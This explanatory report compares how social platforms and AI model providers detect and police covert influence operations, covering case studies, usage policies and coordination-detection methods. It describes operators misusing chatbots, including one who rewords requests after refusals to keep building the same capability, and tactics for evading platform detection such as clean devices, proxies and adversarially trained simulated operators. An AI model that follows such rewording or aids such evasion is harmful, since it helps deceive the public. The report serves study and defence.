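# What AI model providers can learn from a decade of influence-operation enforcement on social platforms

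## Influence operations and the two kinds of company that police them

An influence operation is an organized attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. This concealment distinguishes it from ordinary campaigning and openly state-run media. The operators may work for an intelligence service, a police force, a politician or a firm with paying clients, and they usually speak through invented people or front organizations. They often spread falsehoods, but they do not have to. One of the two Chinese networks in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) posted comments on X that blamed data centers for rising household electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. The comments were deceptive because the operators, who wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in Chinese, posed as Americans.

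Two kinds of company look for these operations and try to shut them down. Platforms distribute content to an audience. The main ones are Meta (Facebook and Instagram), X (called Twitter until 2023) and Google (YouTube). Model providers, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), offer access to AI models through an app or a programming interface. Google belongs in both groups because it also builds the Gemini models. For years, the platforms have worked alongside outside researchers such as Graphika, a company that maps online networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group.

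### The stages of an operation

In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), Nimmo and Hutchins, who both worked at Meta at the time, divided online operations into ten phases, from acquiring email addresses and office space to surviving removal. They called the sequence a kill chain, a computer security term for the series of steps an attacker has to complete. A defender who breaks any one step disrupts at least part of the attack. Not every operation goes through every phase. For influence operations, the sequence can be simplified to planning, building personas and websites, producing content, posting, amplifying, and reporting to the boss or client.

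Planning begins with research. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election, tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments a post drew. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more recent plan in unusual detail. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Under the plan, operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, send complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, stir up anger over the cost of living and American tariffs, accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings, and spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

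The operators then need personas to speak through. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency ran PeaceData, a news website with fictional editors. Nimmo and Hutchins describe how the operators gave these editors computer-generated faces and matching profiles on several networks, advertised for freelance writers on job forums, and used PayPal to pay the real people who answered. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a similar arrangement that the company found in Latin America. A Russian group, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a think tank called the Social Research Center under a fictional director, Mia Clark. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI's evidence indicated the center's local employees did not know they were working for Russians. Fronts of this kind can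 also present themselves as scholarly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

AI use is easiest to recognize at the stage of producing content. All five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) used the company's models to write text, in greater volume and with fewer language errors than the human operators could have managed alone. None relied on AI exclusively; they also posted hand-written texts and memes copied from elsewhere. Operators try to hide their use of AI, but not always successfully. One user who wrote articles praising Russia's role in Africa sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which readers had come to associate with machine-written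 prose. A Ghanaian news site published one of the articles after someone had removed the dashes, which left the text garbled.

Posting takes little effort and often achieves nothing. Nimmo and Hutchins give the example of Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put a blog post about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. To reach real people, operators must also amplify their posts, which they have tried to do with advertisements, popular hashtags, replies to their own posts, and articles pitched to real editors. Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that AI increases output and improves translation but does not solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

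A case from 2026 supports him. A user whom OpenAI linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular drew 57 on an account with 827. Because one prompt had produced all the tweets, OpenAI concluded that follower counts were the more likely explanation for the gap.

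Operators can also use AI to amplify content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of the content went viral. An Iranian operation used an older method, placing articles in the press. Johnson reports that its fake journalists, of whom there were at least seven, placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, often with little reaction from readers.

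Finally, operators report on their work to their superiors. The chain that Nimmo and Hutchins drew up has no separate link for this reporting, and they restricted it to activity that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. Status reports rarely cross a social network, but they do reach a model provider when the author wants help with the wording. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi also had ChatGPT polish periodic reports, one of which recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts had received over 300 shares or comments. Dark Clark's operators discussed wage scales, hiring and firing in their reports, which led OpenAI to judge that they controlled the think tank and were not just employees or observers. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these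 updates gave insight into campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

### From the 2016 election to AI threat reports

The Internet Research Agency began in 2013 in rented offices in Saint Petersburg. Before the 2016 US election, the platforms it used generally had no clear policy against influence operations and no team formally in charge of preventing them, according to François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. Pressure on the companies grew after January 2017, when the US Director of National Intelligence stated with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election.

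In April 2017 Facebook published a white paper by three members of its security team, which extended the team's work from hacking, spam and financial scams to "attempts to manipulate civic discourse". They said only that Facebook's data did not contradict the official finding about who was responsible. The platforms disclosed more in stages over the following year. Twitter checked roughly 450 accounts that Facebook had shared and found that 22 had counterparts on its own service. Google acknowledged its investigation on October 30, 2017, a day before a congressional hearing. In January 2018 Twitter announced that it had notified about 1.4 million people who might have engaged with the agency's accounts.

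At first the companies acted against a particular organization. When Facebook removed another set of pages and accounts in April 2018, it said it did so solely because the Internet Research Agency controlled them. Three months later it introduced a more general category, coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), for networks of accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are. Facebook could then act against a network for its behavior, regardless of who ran it or what it posted.

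Companies then began to publish regularly. Twitter opened a public archive of accounts and posts from state-linked operations in October 2018, Facebook began monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) in March 2020, and Google started a quarterly bulletin that May. The companies differed widely in how much they disclosed. François and douek attribute these disclosures to an unusual moment of political pressure, and they already saw momentum fading by October 2021, when Twitter had added nothing to its archive for about eight months.

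The retreat became clearer after 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October of that year, and some of the research and government bodies that had worked with the platforms later closed. Meta had routinely shown networks to Graphika, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab before taking them down, so that researchers could study the accounts while they were still live. Goldstein (2024) wrote in *Old Meets New in Online Influence* that this practice seemed to have slowed, because few outside reports on takedowns had appeared. That evidence is indirect and concerns only sharing with researchers; Meta was still publishing its own quarterly reports at the time. Meta also continued to remove accounts. It took down thousands that Taiwan had flagged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence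 probe*, at a time when Taiwanese officials worried that Beijing was increasing its online efforts to sway voters before elections.

Model providers began policing influence operations while the platforms were pulling back. OpenAI published its first report on influence operations on May 30, 2024, covering two operations from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Three of the five were already known from platform enforcement or outside research: Doppelganger, Spamouflage and the International Union of Virtual Media. OpenAI wrote that years of reporting by platforms and open-source researchers had helped make its investigations possible. Anthropic described the operator with 100 personas in a report dated March 2025 and released on April 23.

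The early cases had little reach. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, Nimmo's six-category measure of how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts, and none of the first five scored above 2. In October 2026, OpenAI gave the Iranian journalists a 4 and Dark Clark a 5. Dark Clark had circulated a fake audio clip in Bolivia in which a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued an official denial.

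### What each kind of company can see

Model providers inherited much of the platforms' vocabulary, but they encounter influence operations at a different stage. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that operators most often used the company's models in an "intermediate phase", after they had acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they had released finished posts or articles. Email and internet providers are upstream of that phase, and social platforms are downstream.

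| | Platform | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Accounts and their technical traces, posts, connections between accounts, and the audience's response on its own service | Requests, drafts, translations and code, including requests the model refused; sometimes plans and status reports |
| What it can stop | Accounts, pages, groups, ads and posts on its own service | Use of its own models, by refusing a request or banning an account |
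| What it usually cannot know | What the operators planned in private, and much of what they do on other services | Where the output went, who saw it, and what the operators do with other tools |

Both kinds of company dealt with the campaign against Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but about two weeks later the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model. OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet for a hashtag from the report and found it in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, attached to memes with very few views. But the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days, so the investigators were probably looking at remnants. OpenAI wrote that it could not prove or disprove all of the user's claims, in part because some of the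 evidence was available only to social media platforms. It knew the campaign's purpose and had read the operators' own summary, but the platforms held the accounts and the audience figures.

Losing access to a model affects some operators more than others. Shortly before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, OpenAI banned an operation it called A2Z, which wrote mainly about Azerbaijan and its neighbors. The social media accounts that OpenAI had identified then posted nothing during the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. The timing suggests that the ban disrupted the operation, although the operators could have continued through accounts that OpenAI had not found. The Chinese teams were less vulnerable to a ban. According to their status reports, they had hundreds of staff and had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, open-weight models that they could run on their own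 machines without any provider being able to monitor them.

A model provider also has to interpret requests that look innocent. Translating an article, writing a short biography and fixing a website's code are ordinary tasks, and a single request seldom reveals its purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore describes an approach based on patterns of behavior rather than isolated interactions with a model. A platform has more evidence of such patterns because it can watch how accounts behave toward one another and the public. It also holds back-end data that outsiders cannot collect, which is why Goldstein counts the attributions in Meta's reports among the strongest in the field.

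Yet a chatbot's logs can contain some of the information a platform would most like to have. The operators behind the data center comments, probably employees of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, had ChatGPT edit a report on how to operate on Facebook. They had studied Facebook's groups, advertising tools, recommendation systems and reporting mechanisms. They planned to keep backup accounts and to separate the activity of different accounts so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. Facebook could have observed the resulting accounts, but the reasoning behind them was in the report that ChatGPT edited.

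In August 2024, the two kinds of company combined what they knew about an Iranian operation. Microsoft published web domains used by a network it called STORM-2035. OpenAI used them to find related ChatGPT accounts, and discovered that the same people were also writing posts for accounts on X and one on Instagram. It shared this with other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted users in Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

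## Deciding what breaks the rules

Before a company can look for influence operations, it has to decide what it prohibits. Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) divides disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behavior and harmful content, a scheme known as the ABC framework.

Suppose the Internet Research Agency runs a Facebook page of patriotic memes under invented American names. Under an actor rule, Facebook removes the page because the agency controls it. Under a behavior rule, Facebook removes it because the people running it, whoever they are, have faked their identities. Under a content rule, Facebook removes it only if a meme is itself objectionable, for example because it incites violence.

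### Why platforms settled on behavior

Platforms had already enforced rules that didn't depend on a post's content. François and douek trace behavior rules to the fight against spam, and note that platforms had used actor rules against ISIS. Investigators can apply an actor rule only once they know who runs an account. Facebook removed the agency's pages in April 2018 because the agency ran them, which would not have justified removing an identical network run by people Facebook couldn't identify.

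Content rules raise a different problem, because many influence operations post opinions or links to genuine news that anyone else would be free to post. The Transatlantic Working Group (2019), an expert group on content moderation and free expression, observed that American public debate was mostly about actors and governments concentrated on content, while the technology industry had invested in detecting coordinated behavior. Its press release, *A ‘Disinformation ABC’ & other strategies to address malevolent speech online* (2019), urged policymakers not to base decisions on content, because much so-called fake news "may be odious but protected speech".

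Reddit applied this distinction in October 2019, after other platforms had reported coordinated propaganda about Hong Kong. It found plenty of low-quality, one-sided posts in two communities, r/sino and r/Hong_Kong, but no indication of widespread coordination. Reddit's rules prohibited coordinated action but not one-sided posts.

Coordination alone is a poor test, however, because volunteers who agree to post the same hashtag at noon are also coordinating. François and douek cite media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's argument that no clean line separates coordinated efforts from users' genuine output. A workable rule must also require deception, which the platforms defined differently.

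### Three platform definitions

Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) defined the deception as the use of fake accounts, which had to be central to the operation. The rule covered domestic as well as foreign networks. Facebook could also remove a real person's account if that person played a key part in coordinating the fake ones. In 2018, the company tried to explain the policy using dots connected by lines on a whiteboard. François and douek found this unhelpful, but they still counted the definition among the most detailed that any platform had offered.

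Twitter prohibited all "platform manipulation", but its public archive of information operations included only manipulation it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. It would presumably suspend the accounts in a private firm's network without adding them to the archive. Google reported on "coordinated influence operation campaigns", foreign and domestic, but never precisely defined the phrase. François and douek concluded from the cases Google published that its category was broader than Twitter's and seemingly narrower than Facebook's.

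| | Category | Test for including a network | Two US domestic networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Fake accounts are central; any operator | Disclosed both |
| Twitter | Information operations (archive) | Reliable attribution to a state-linked actor | Left both out |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | No precise public definition | Left both out |

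Facebook linked one of the two American networks to Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, and the other to Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump, and his associates. Both networks had spread across several platforms. Twitter also banned accounts in the Turning Point case but left the network out of its archive because no state was involved. Google did not say whether it had investigated. Anyone who relied on Twitter's archive or Google's bulletins would have missed these networks and might have concluded that Americans faced influence operations only from abroad. Facebook's CIB reports, in turn, did not include Spamouflage, a Chinese network on which Google and Twitter published data.

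Members of Congress nonetheless praised all three companies for their work against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", as if the phrase had an agreed technical meaning. TikTok copied it into its own rules without defining it. Such loose categories also gave companies some freedom to choose which cases to publish.

### Fifty comments and no posts

The behavior rule is harder for a model provider to apply than it was for Facebook, because any deceptive posting happens later, on another company's service. Suppose a user asks for 50 short comments on electricity prices. The user might be testing a spam filter, preparing a classroom exercise or writing posts for 50 fake accounts, and the comments could be identical in all three cases.

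Sometimes a user's instructions reveal the purpose of a request, so the provider does not have to guess it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who used Claude to write tweets in batches of 50, many of which praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity tariffs. The operator told the model to make the tweets look like spontaneous grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign.

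Other operators are more careful, or learn to be. In a case involving Malaysian politics, Claude refused several requests, and the user negotiated more sanitized wording to keep building the same capability. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, asked for a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. An honest publisher automating a website might ask for the same. Much of the evidence of deception was on the public internet, where investigators found about 70 supposedly independent news sites on shared infrastructure, carrying articles signed by journalists who did not exist. The sites once published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

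A behavior rule can work for a model provider, but it has to be about the output's purpose. The provider infers that purpose from the instructions, the pattern of requests across an account, and whatever it can find online.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, has a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". It prohibits creating or operating fake personas, accounts, media outlets and organizations "in order to mislead people about their origin or attribution", about how widely a view is held, or about whether they are dealing with a human. Users may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content or messaging intended to influence public opinion". They also may not build or sell tools for such campaigns, so writing software to run fake accounts breaks the rule even if no account has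 posted yet. The policy lists "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as an example of what such tools might be used for, but does not define the term.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company already prohibited this conduct, but under restrictions scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A change in the enforcement paragraph may matter more. Anthropic used to reserve the right to act "if we learn" of a violation and now reserves it "if we suspect" one, according to a comparison of the two texts in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. The lower threshold suits a company that seldom sees the deceptive post itself, but it also makes it easier to penalize innocent users.

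OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are shorter and do not mention influence operations by name. They prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and, separately, "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from taking part in an election. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the company's policies rule out "deception about the origin of AI-generated content", which comes closest to the platforms' idea of inauthentic behavior.

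Anthropic and OpenAI both base their rules on more than behavior. Anthropic prohibits "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", which is a content rule, and forbids customers from giving access to people it has banned, which is an actor rule. OpenAI bans political campaigning even when nobody is deceived.

Anthropic used to have an even broader ban. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) told users not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". The company narrowed this in 2025 because, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users had complained that the blanket approach got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept a ban on personalized voter targeting, but Rijo reports that it dropped that ban in November 2026.

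A broad ban on political conversations can catch a lot of ordinary activity. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%. Anthropic could count only the violations it recognized, but even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the great majority of political conversations would still be legitimate.

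### The consultant, the agency and the translator

A campaign consultant who wants help with emails to voters will get different answers from the two companies. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The consultant may use ChatGPT to summarize polls, write internal memos, brainstorm slogans and draft a speech that a person will deliver. The consultant may not use it to create campaign emails or texts, decide which voter should receive which message, or tailor messages to groups of voters. These limits apply even if a human reviews every message before it goes out and the candidate openly signs it. OpenAI says they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

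Anthropic has no equivalent ban. The consultant may use Claude to write the emails as long as the emails are truthful about who sent them and comply with the other rules, such as those on privacy. Automated messages sent to voters at scale must not conceal their artificial origin.

Whether a marketing agency breaks the rules depends more on whether it disguises its promotion than on what its client does. The Kenyan operator, working for retail brands under a marketing persona, reused the political template word for word to turn a promotional broadcast into tweets that looked organic, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic applies its new section to both political and commercial deception, so faking enthusiasm for a shop is as much a violation as faking it for a minister. The same agency could still use Claude to write an advertisement that customers would recognize as one. Under OpenAI's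 rules, which divide the work differently, the political tweets would probably count as scaled campaigning or deceit, depending on what they advocated, and the retail tweets as deceit or spam.

Translation is harder to classify because the translator may have no say in how a client uses the text. OpenAI lets campaigns use its models for translation, but its guidance prohibits any workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". Translating a candidate's speech for volunteers is allowed under that rule, but turning one fundraising email into versions for several language communities probably isn't.

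Anthropic does not restrict translation as such, and its wording depends on intent. A translator at a front organization like Dark Clark's think tank, whose local employees reportedly did not know they were working for Russians, would not be "intentionally" concealing anything, though the operators would be. But a company that sees only the translator's account may have trouble telling whether the user is an unwitting employee or an operator.

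### Editors at openly state-run outlets

In 2026, Anthropic banned a contractor with links to Russia whose work was close to translation. The contractor took material from Telegram channels and used Claude to write Latin American Spanish articles for Sputnik en Español, a Russian state outlet that publishes under its own name. Some of the output also went to a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. A presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo supervised the work.

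The contractor's account was one of four that Anthropic grouped as GTG-24015, its label for people using Claude to produce content for Russian state media. Anthropic had high confidence that the accounts' output reached outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. It could not tell what share of those outlets' work involved Claude. The published items it could match to the accounts ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy read on air.

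A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and RIA Novosti, and other outlets in Russia and Moldova repeated them, which made the stories seem independently confirmed. The editor also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025.

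Another user, an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet, had Claude write tickers, screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines. The source material came from Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry. At least one item went to air.

The deception in the first two cases is fairly clear. The contractor supplied a disguised channel, and the editor spread fabrications through a chain of outlets that made them look corroborated. In the broadcast employee's case, Anthropic did not report any fake persona, disguised outlet or specific false claim. Viewers of a state channel can find out who runs it, and writing captions from official statements is a routine newsroom job. That ban is hard to explain by behavior alone and looks more like enforcement of an actor rule against Russian state media.

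Anthropic's definition of influence operations leaves room for such a ban because it does not require concealment. It covers efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically" while hiding their origin, sponsorship or coordination. But when Anthropic announced its new policy, it described state media outlets using Claude to run "networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites", which does not fit someone writing captions for an established broadcaster. An explicit rule against serving state propaganda outlets would be clearer, though Anthropic would then have to say which government-funded broadcasters the rule covered.

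### Do the bans police viewpoint?

Journalists elsewhere may also use Claude to condense official statements into headlines. If Anthropic treats the caption writer differently because it regards the Russian statements as propaganda, it is punishing a point of view. A rule about behavior does not fully answer this objection, because someone still has to decide which behavior is illegitimate. François and douek made this point about social platforms and described the platforms' decisions as subjective judgments, not technical findings.

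Anthropic says it acts against deception on any side, and its published cases give that some support. The nine operations in its September 2026 report include three Iranian state institutions, but also a network linked to the Mojahedin, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. The Kenyan tweets favored the governing side, while a fake-news operation in Bangladesh promoted a party that had lost power. LKM's sites took different political positions in different countries. These cases make a simple partisan bias unlikely, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish, so they can't show whether it treats similar cases alike.

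Both companies also point to the neutrality of their models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor, and reports scores of 95% and 96% for two models on a test of even-handedness. OpenAI also runs political bias tests. A separate Anthropic test bears more directly on the rules, because it penalizes wrongful refusals as well as wrongful help. It paired 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated influence operations over several exchanges, the figures were 94% and 90%. But all of these tests measure the models' responses, not the judgment of the Anthropic investigators who decided to remove the editors.

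Those investigators have to make difficult judgments partly because Anthropic now permits open political advocacy but prohibits deceptive advocacy. OpenAI avoids some of these judgments by refusing to produce campaign messages at scale for any candidate or party, so it does not need to work out whether a campaign is honest. Users can appeal decisions they think are mistaken. The rule also prevents honest campaigns from using ChatGPT to write signed emails to their own supporters.

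## Finding the operators

Companies usually find influence operations by combining two methods. Investigators follow a lead from one suspicious account to others, and software searches large numbers of accounts for signs of common control. Platforms have done both for years, using records of logins, posts and ad payments. Model providers have adapted the same methods to conversations.

### From one account to a network

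An investigation needs a starting point, known as a seed. It may be an account that an automated system flagged, a page that resembles one the company has already removed, or a name in a tip from outside. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes one network, based in Israel, that Meta found while investigating suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior in the region, and another that it found after OpenAI passed on information.

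Investigators then look for accounts linked to the seed by something strangers rarely share, such as a device, internet address, phone number or payment method. Platforms publish little about how they weigh these traces, but operators' precautions suggest what they expect a platform to check. An Iranian network that targeted several African countries used proxy servers, which hide a user's real internet address, and "clean" devices with no history that could tie the accounts together. Another Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, used separate operators and devices for each of its fake media brands. A Russian network registered its accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its personas supposedly lived.

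Suppose the seed is a Facebook page that poses as a Hungarian news outlet. The platform can see which accounts administer the page, which other pages those accounts run and who pays for the ads. Each new account becomes a seed in turn, until the remaining links are too weak to follow. Meta removed a real network of this kind, made up of six Facebook accounts and four pages, before Hungary's 2026 election. The operators had set up some of the pages months earlier and filled them with legitimate news. They renamed the pages at the same time, just before the campaign began, which unconnected publishers would be unlikely to do.

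Technical traces can expose accounts that a classifier of posts would miss because the accounts have never posted. Meta also described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they had aged.

But shared traces can mislead, because a family may share a computer and everyone in a student residence may appear to use the same internet address. An investigator has to look at the accounts and decide whether the people behind them are who they say they are. Under Meta's rule, the investigator also has to establish that false identities are central to what the network does, which shared devices cannot show.

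### Comparing thousands of accounts at once

Researchers outside the platforms cannot see devices or payments, but they can compare public posts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for doing so. They assumed that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising degree of similarity is evidence of coordination. The method does not need a list of known operators to learn from. It works as follows:

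1. Choose a behavior that coordinated accounts are likely to share, such as posting the same links, retweeting the same messages or being active at the same times. To compare times, Pacheco and colleagues divided their data into 30-minute periods.
2. Remove accounts with too little activity to judge. The minimum was ten retweets in one of their tests and eight posts in another.
3. Turn each account into a list of numbers, called a vector, with one entry for each link (or retweet, or time period). The entry is the number of times the account used that link, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer links.
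4. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. It is 1 if the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 if the accounts have nothing in common.
5. Keep only the strongest connections. In the tests on retweets and posting times, these were the top 0.5%.
6. Group accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, into clusters, and have a person inspect them.

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses ln(1 + N/n) as the weight in step 3, where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the link. Suppose that half of 1,000 accounts shared a popular news story, while only four shared each of three obscure articles. The last four columns show how often accounts A, B, C and D posted each link.

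| Link | Accounts sharing it | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular story | 500 | 1.10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Obscure article 1 | 4 | 5.53 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obscure article 2 | 4 | 5.53 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Obscure article 3 | 4 | 5.53 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the counts by the weights gives A the vector (1.10, 11.05, 5.53, 0) and B the vector (2.20, 5.53, 5.53, 0). Their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, or 94.0 / (12.40 × 8.12) = 0.93. The similarity of B and C is only 0.14, because all they share is the popular story. Without the weights, the two figures would be 0.83 and 0.77, and C would look almost as suspicious as A.

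With a threshold of 0.6, A stays connected to B, and B to D (0.68), while C drops out. A and D have a similarity of only 0.45, but they end up in the same cluster because both are connected to B.

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of behavior on Twitter. In data on the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria, they found one cluster of accounts that retweeted attacks on the group and another that retweeted defenses of it. In data from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they looked for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags. The largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts that had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent Donald Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. These accounts were certainly coordinated, but not necessarily fake. Share buttons on news websites can also lead strangers to post identical text.

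Strict filtering removes many of these coincidences. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applied a version of the method to five kinds of behavior and kept only clusters of at least six accounts. That left 542 accounts in 11 clusters, or 1.1% of the 49,333 users who had shown any similarity.

A fixed threshold also treats very active accounts unfairly. Two people who each post hundreds of popular hashtags will share many of them by chance. Silva and colleagues estimated that, if accounts chose hashtags at random, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts would rise from about 0.2 at ten uses to above 0.9 at 500. In data on a Cuban operation, they found two pairs of accounts that each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

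They solved this by comparing each pair with a random baseline, or null model. They simulated 100,000 pairs with the same levels of activity as the real pair, drawing each simulated account's links or hashtags at random in proportion to their popularity. If k simulated pairs are at least as similar as the real pair, the p-value is (1 + k) / 100,001, and a small value means the similarity is hard to explain by chance. They calculated separate p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, multiplied them together, and then multiplied across all of an account's partners to rank the accounts by suspicion.

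The researchers tested the ranking on nine operations that a platform had already identified. On average, a randomly chosen operator had about a 75% chance of ranking as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary user, compared with 50% for guessing. The chance was almost 100% for a Venezuelan operation but 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The scores also left out accounts without enough shared activity to analyze. Only 124 of the 699 accounts in a Chinese operation had enough, so even a perfect ranking would have missed most of that network.

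### Campaigns the software has not seen

Another approach is to train a classifier on removed accounts and use it to look for more. This works very well as long as the new accounts resemble the old ones. Researchers often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops if a classifier misses operators or flags innocent users. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) reports a score of 0.98 on later activity by known campaigns but 0.71 on unfamiliar ones. The second score was lower mainly because the classifier flagged more legitimate activity.

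*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports an even larger drop. Detectors trained and tested on the same state actor averaged between 0.84 and 0.92, but they scored 0.52 to 0.55 on a different actor. Nobody in the archived data was trying to evade these detectors, so the drop came entirely from differences between the campaigns.

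To prepare a detector for operators who do adapt, Tian and Rizoiu built simulated ones. Each simulated operator chose the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. It took turns training with a detector that was learning to catch it. Tian and Rizoiu then trained a single detector on all the simulated operators, from the easiest to catch to the hardest. It scored 0.81 on unfamiliar real actors, compared with 0.62 for a detector trained only on the archive. The simulated operators that tried to attract engagement became easier to catch, because they learned the rapid, emotional retweeting typical of campaigns that Twitter had already removed.

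Not every test shows such a steep decline. In *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024), a system trained on the Internet Research Agency's accounts found 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, or 94%. Training on a Russian campaign with three accounts worked poorly, so some of the failures in other tests may come from a lack of examples. In the worst case, the system wrongly flagged 11 of 629 ordinary accounts, about 1.75%. At that rate, a service with 10 million users would wrongly flag about 175,000 of them.

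### Searching conversations

The most direct tool for a model provider, which has no retweets to compare, is a classifier that scans users' requests and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are Claude models, and several can run during a conversation, each checking for a different kind of violation. If one flags a likely attempt to generate spam, the system can steer Claude's answer with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering. Repeated violations can lead to a review of the account.

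Classifiers are less useful when every request is harmless by itself. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers. A provider cannot tell which from a score for that one click, but might be able to from the user's other requests.

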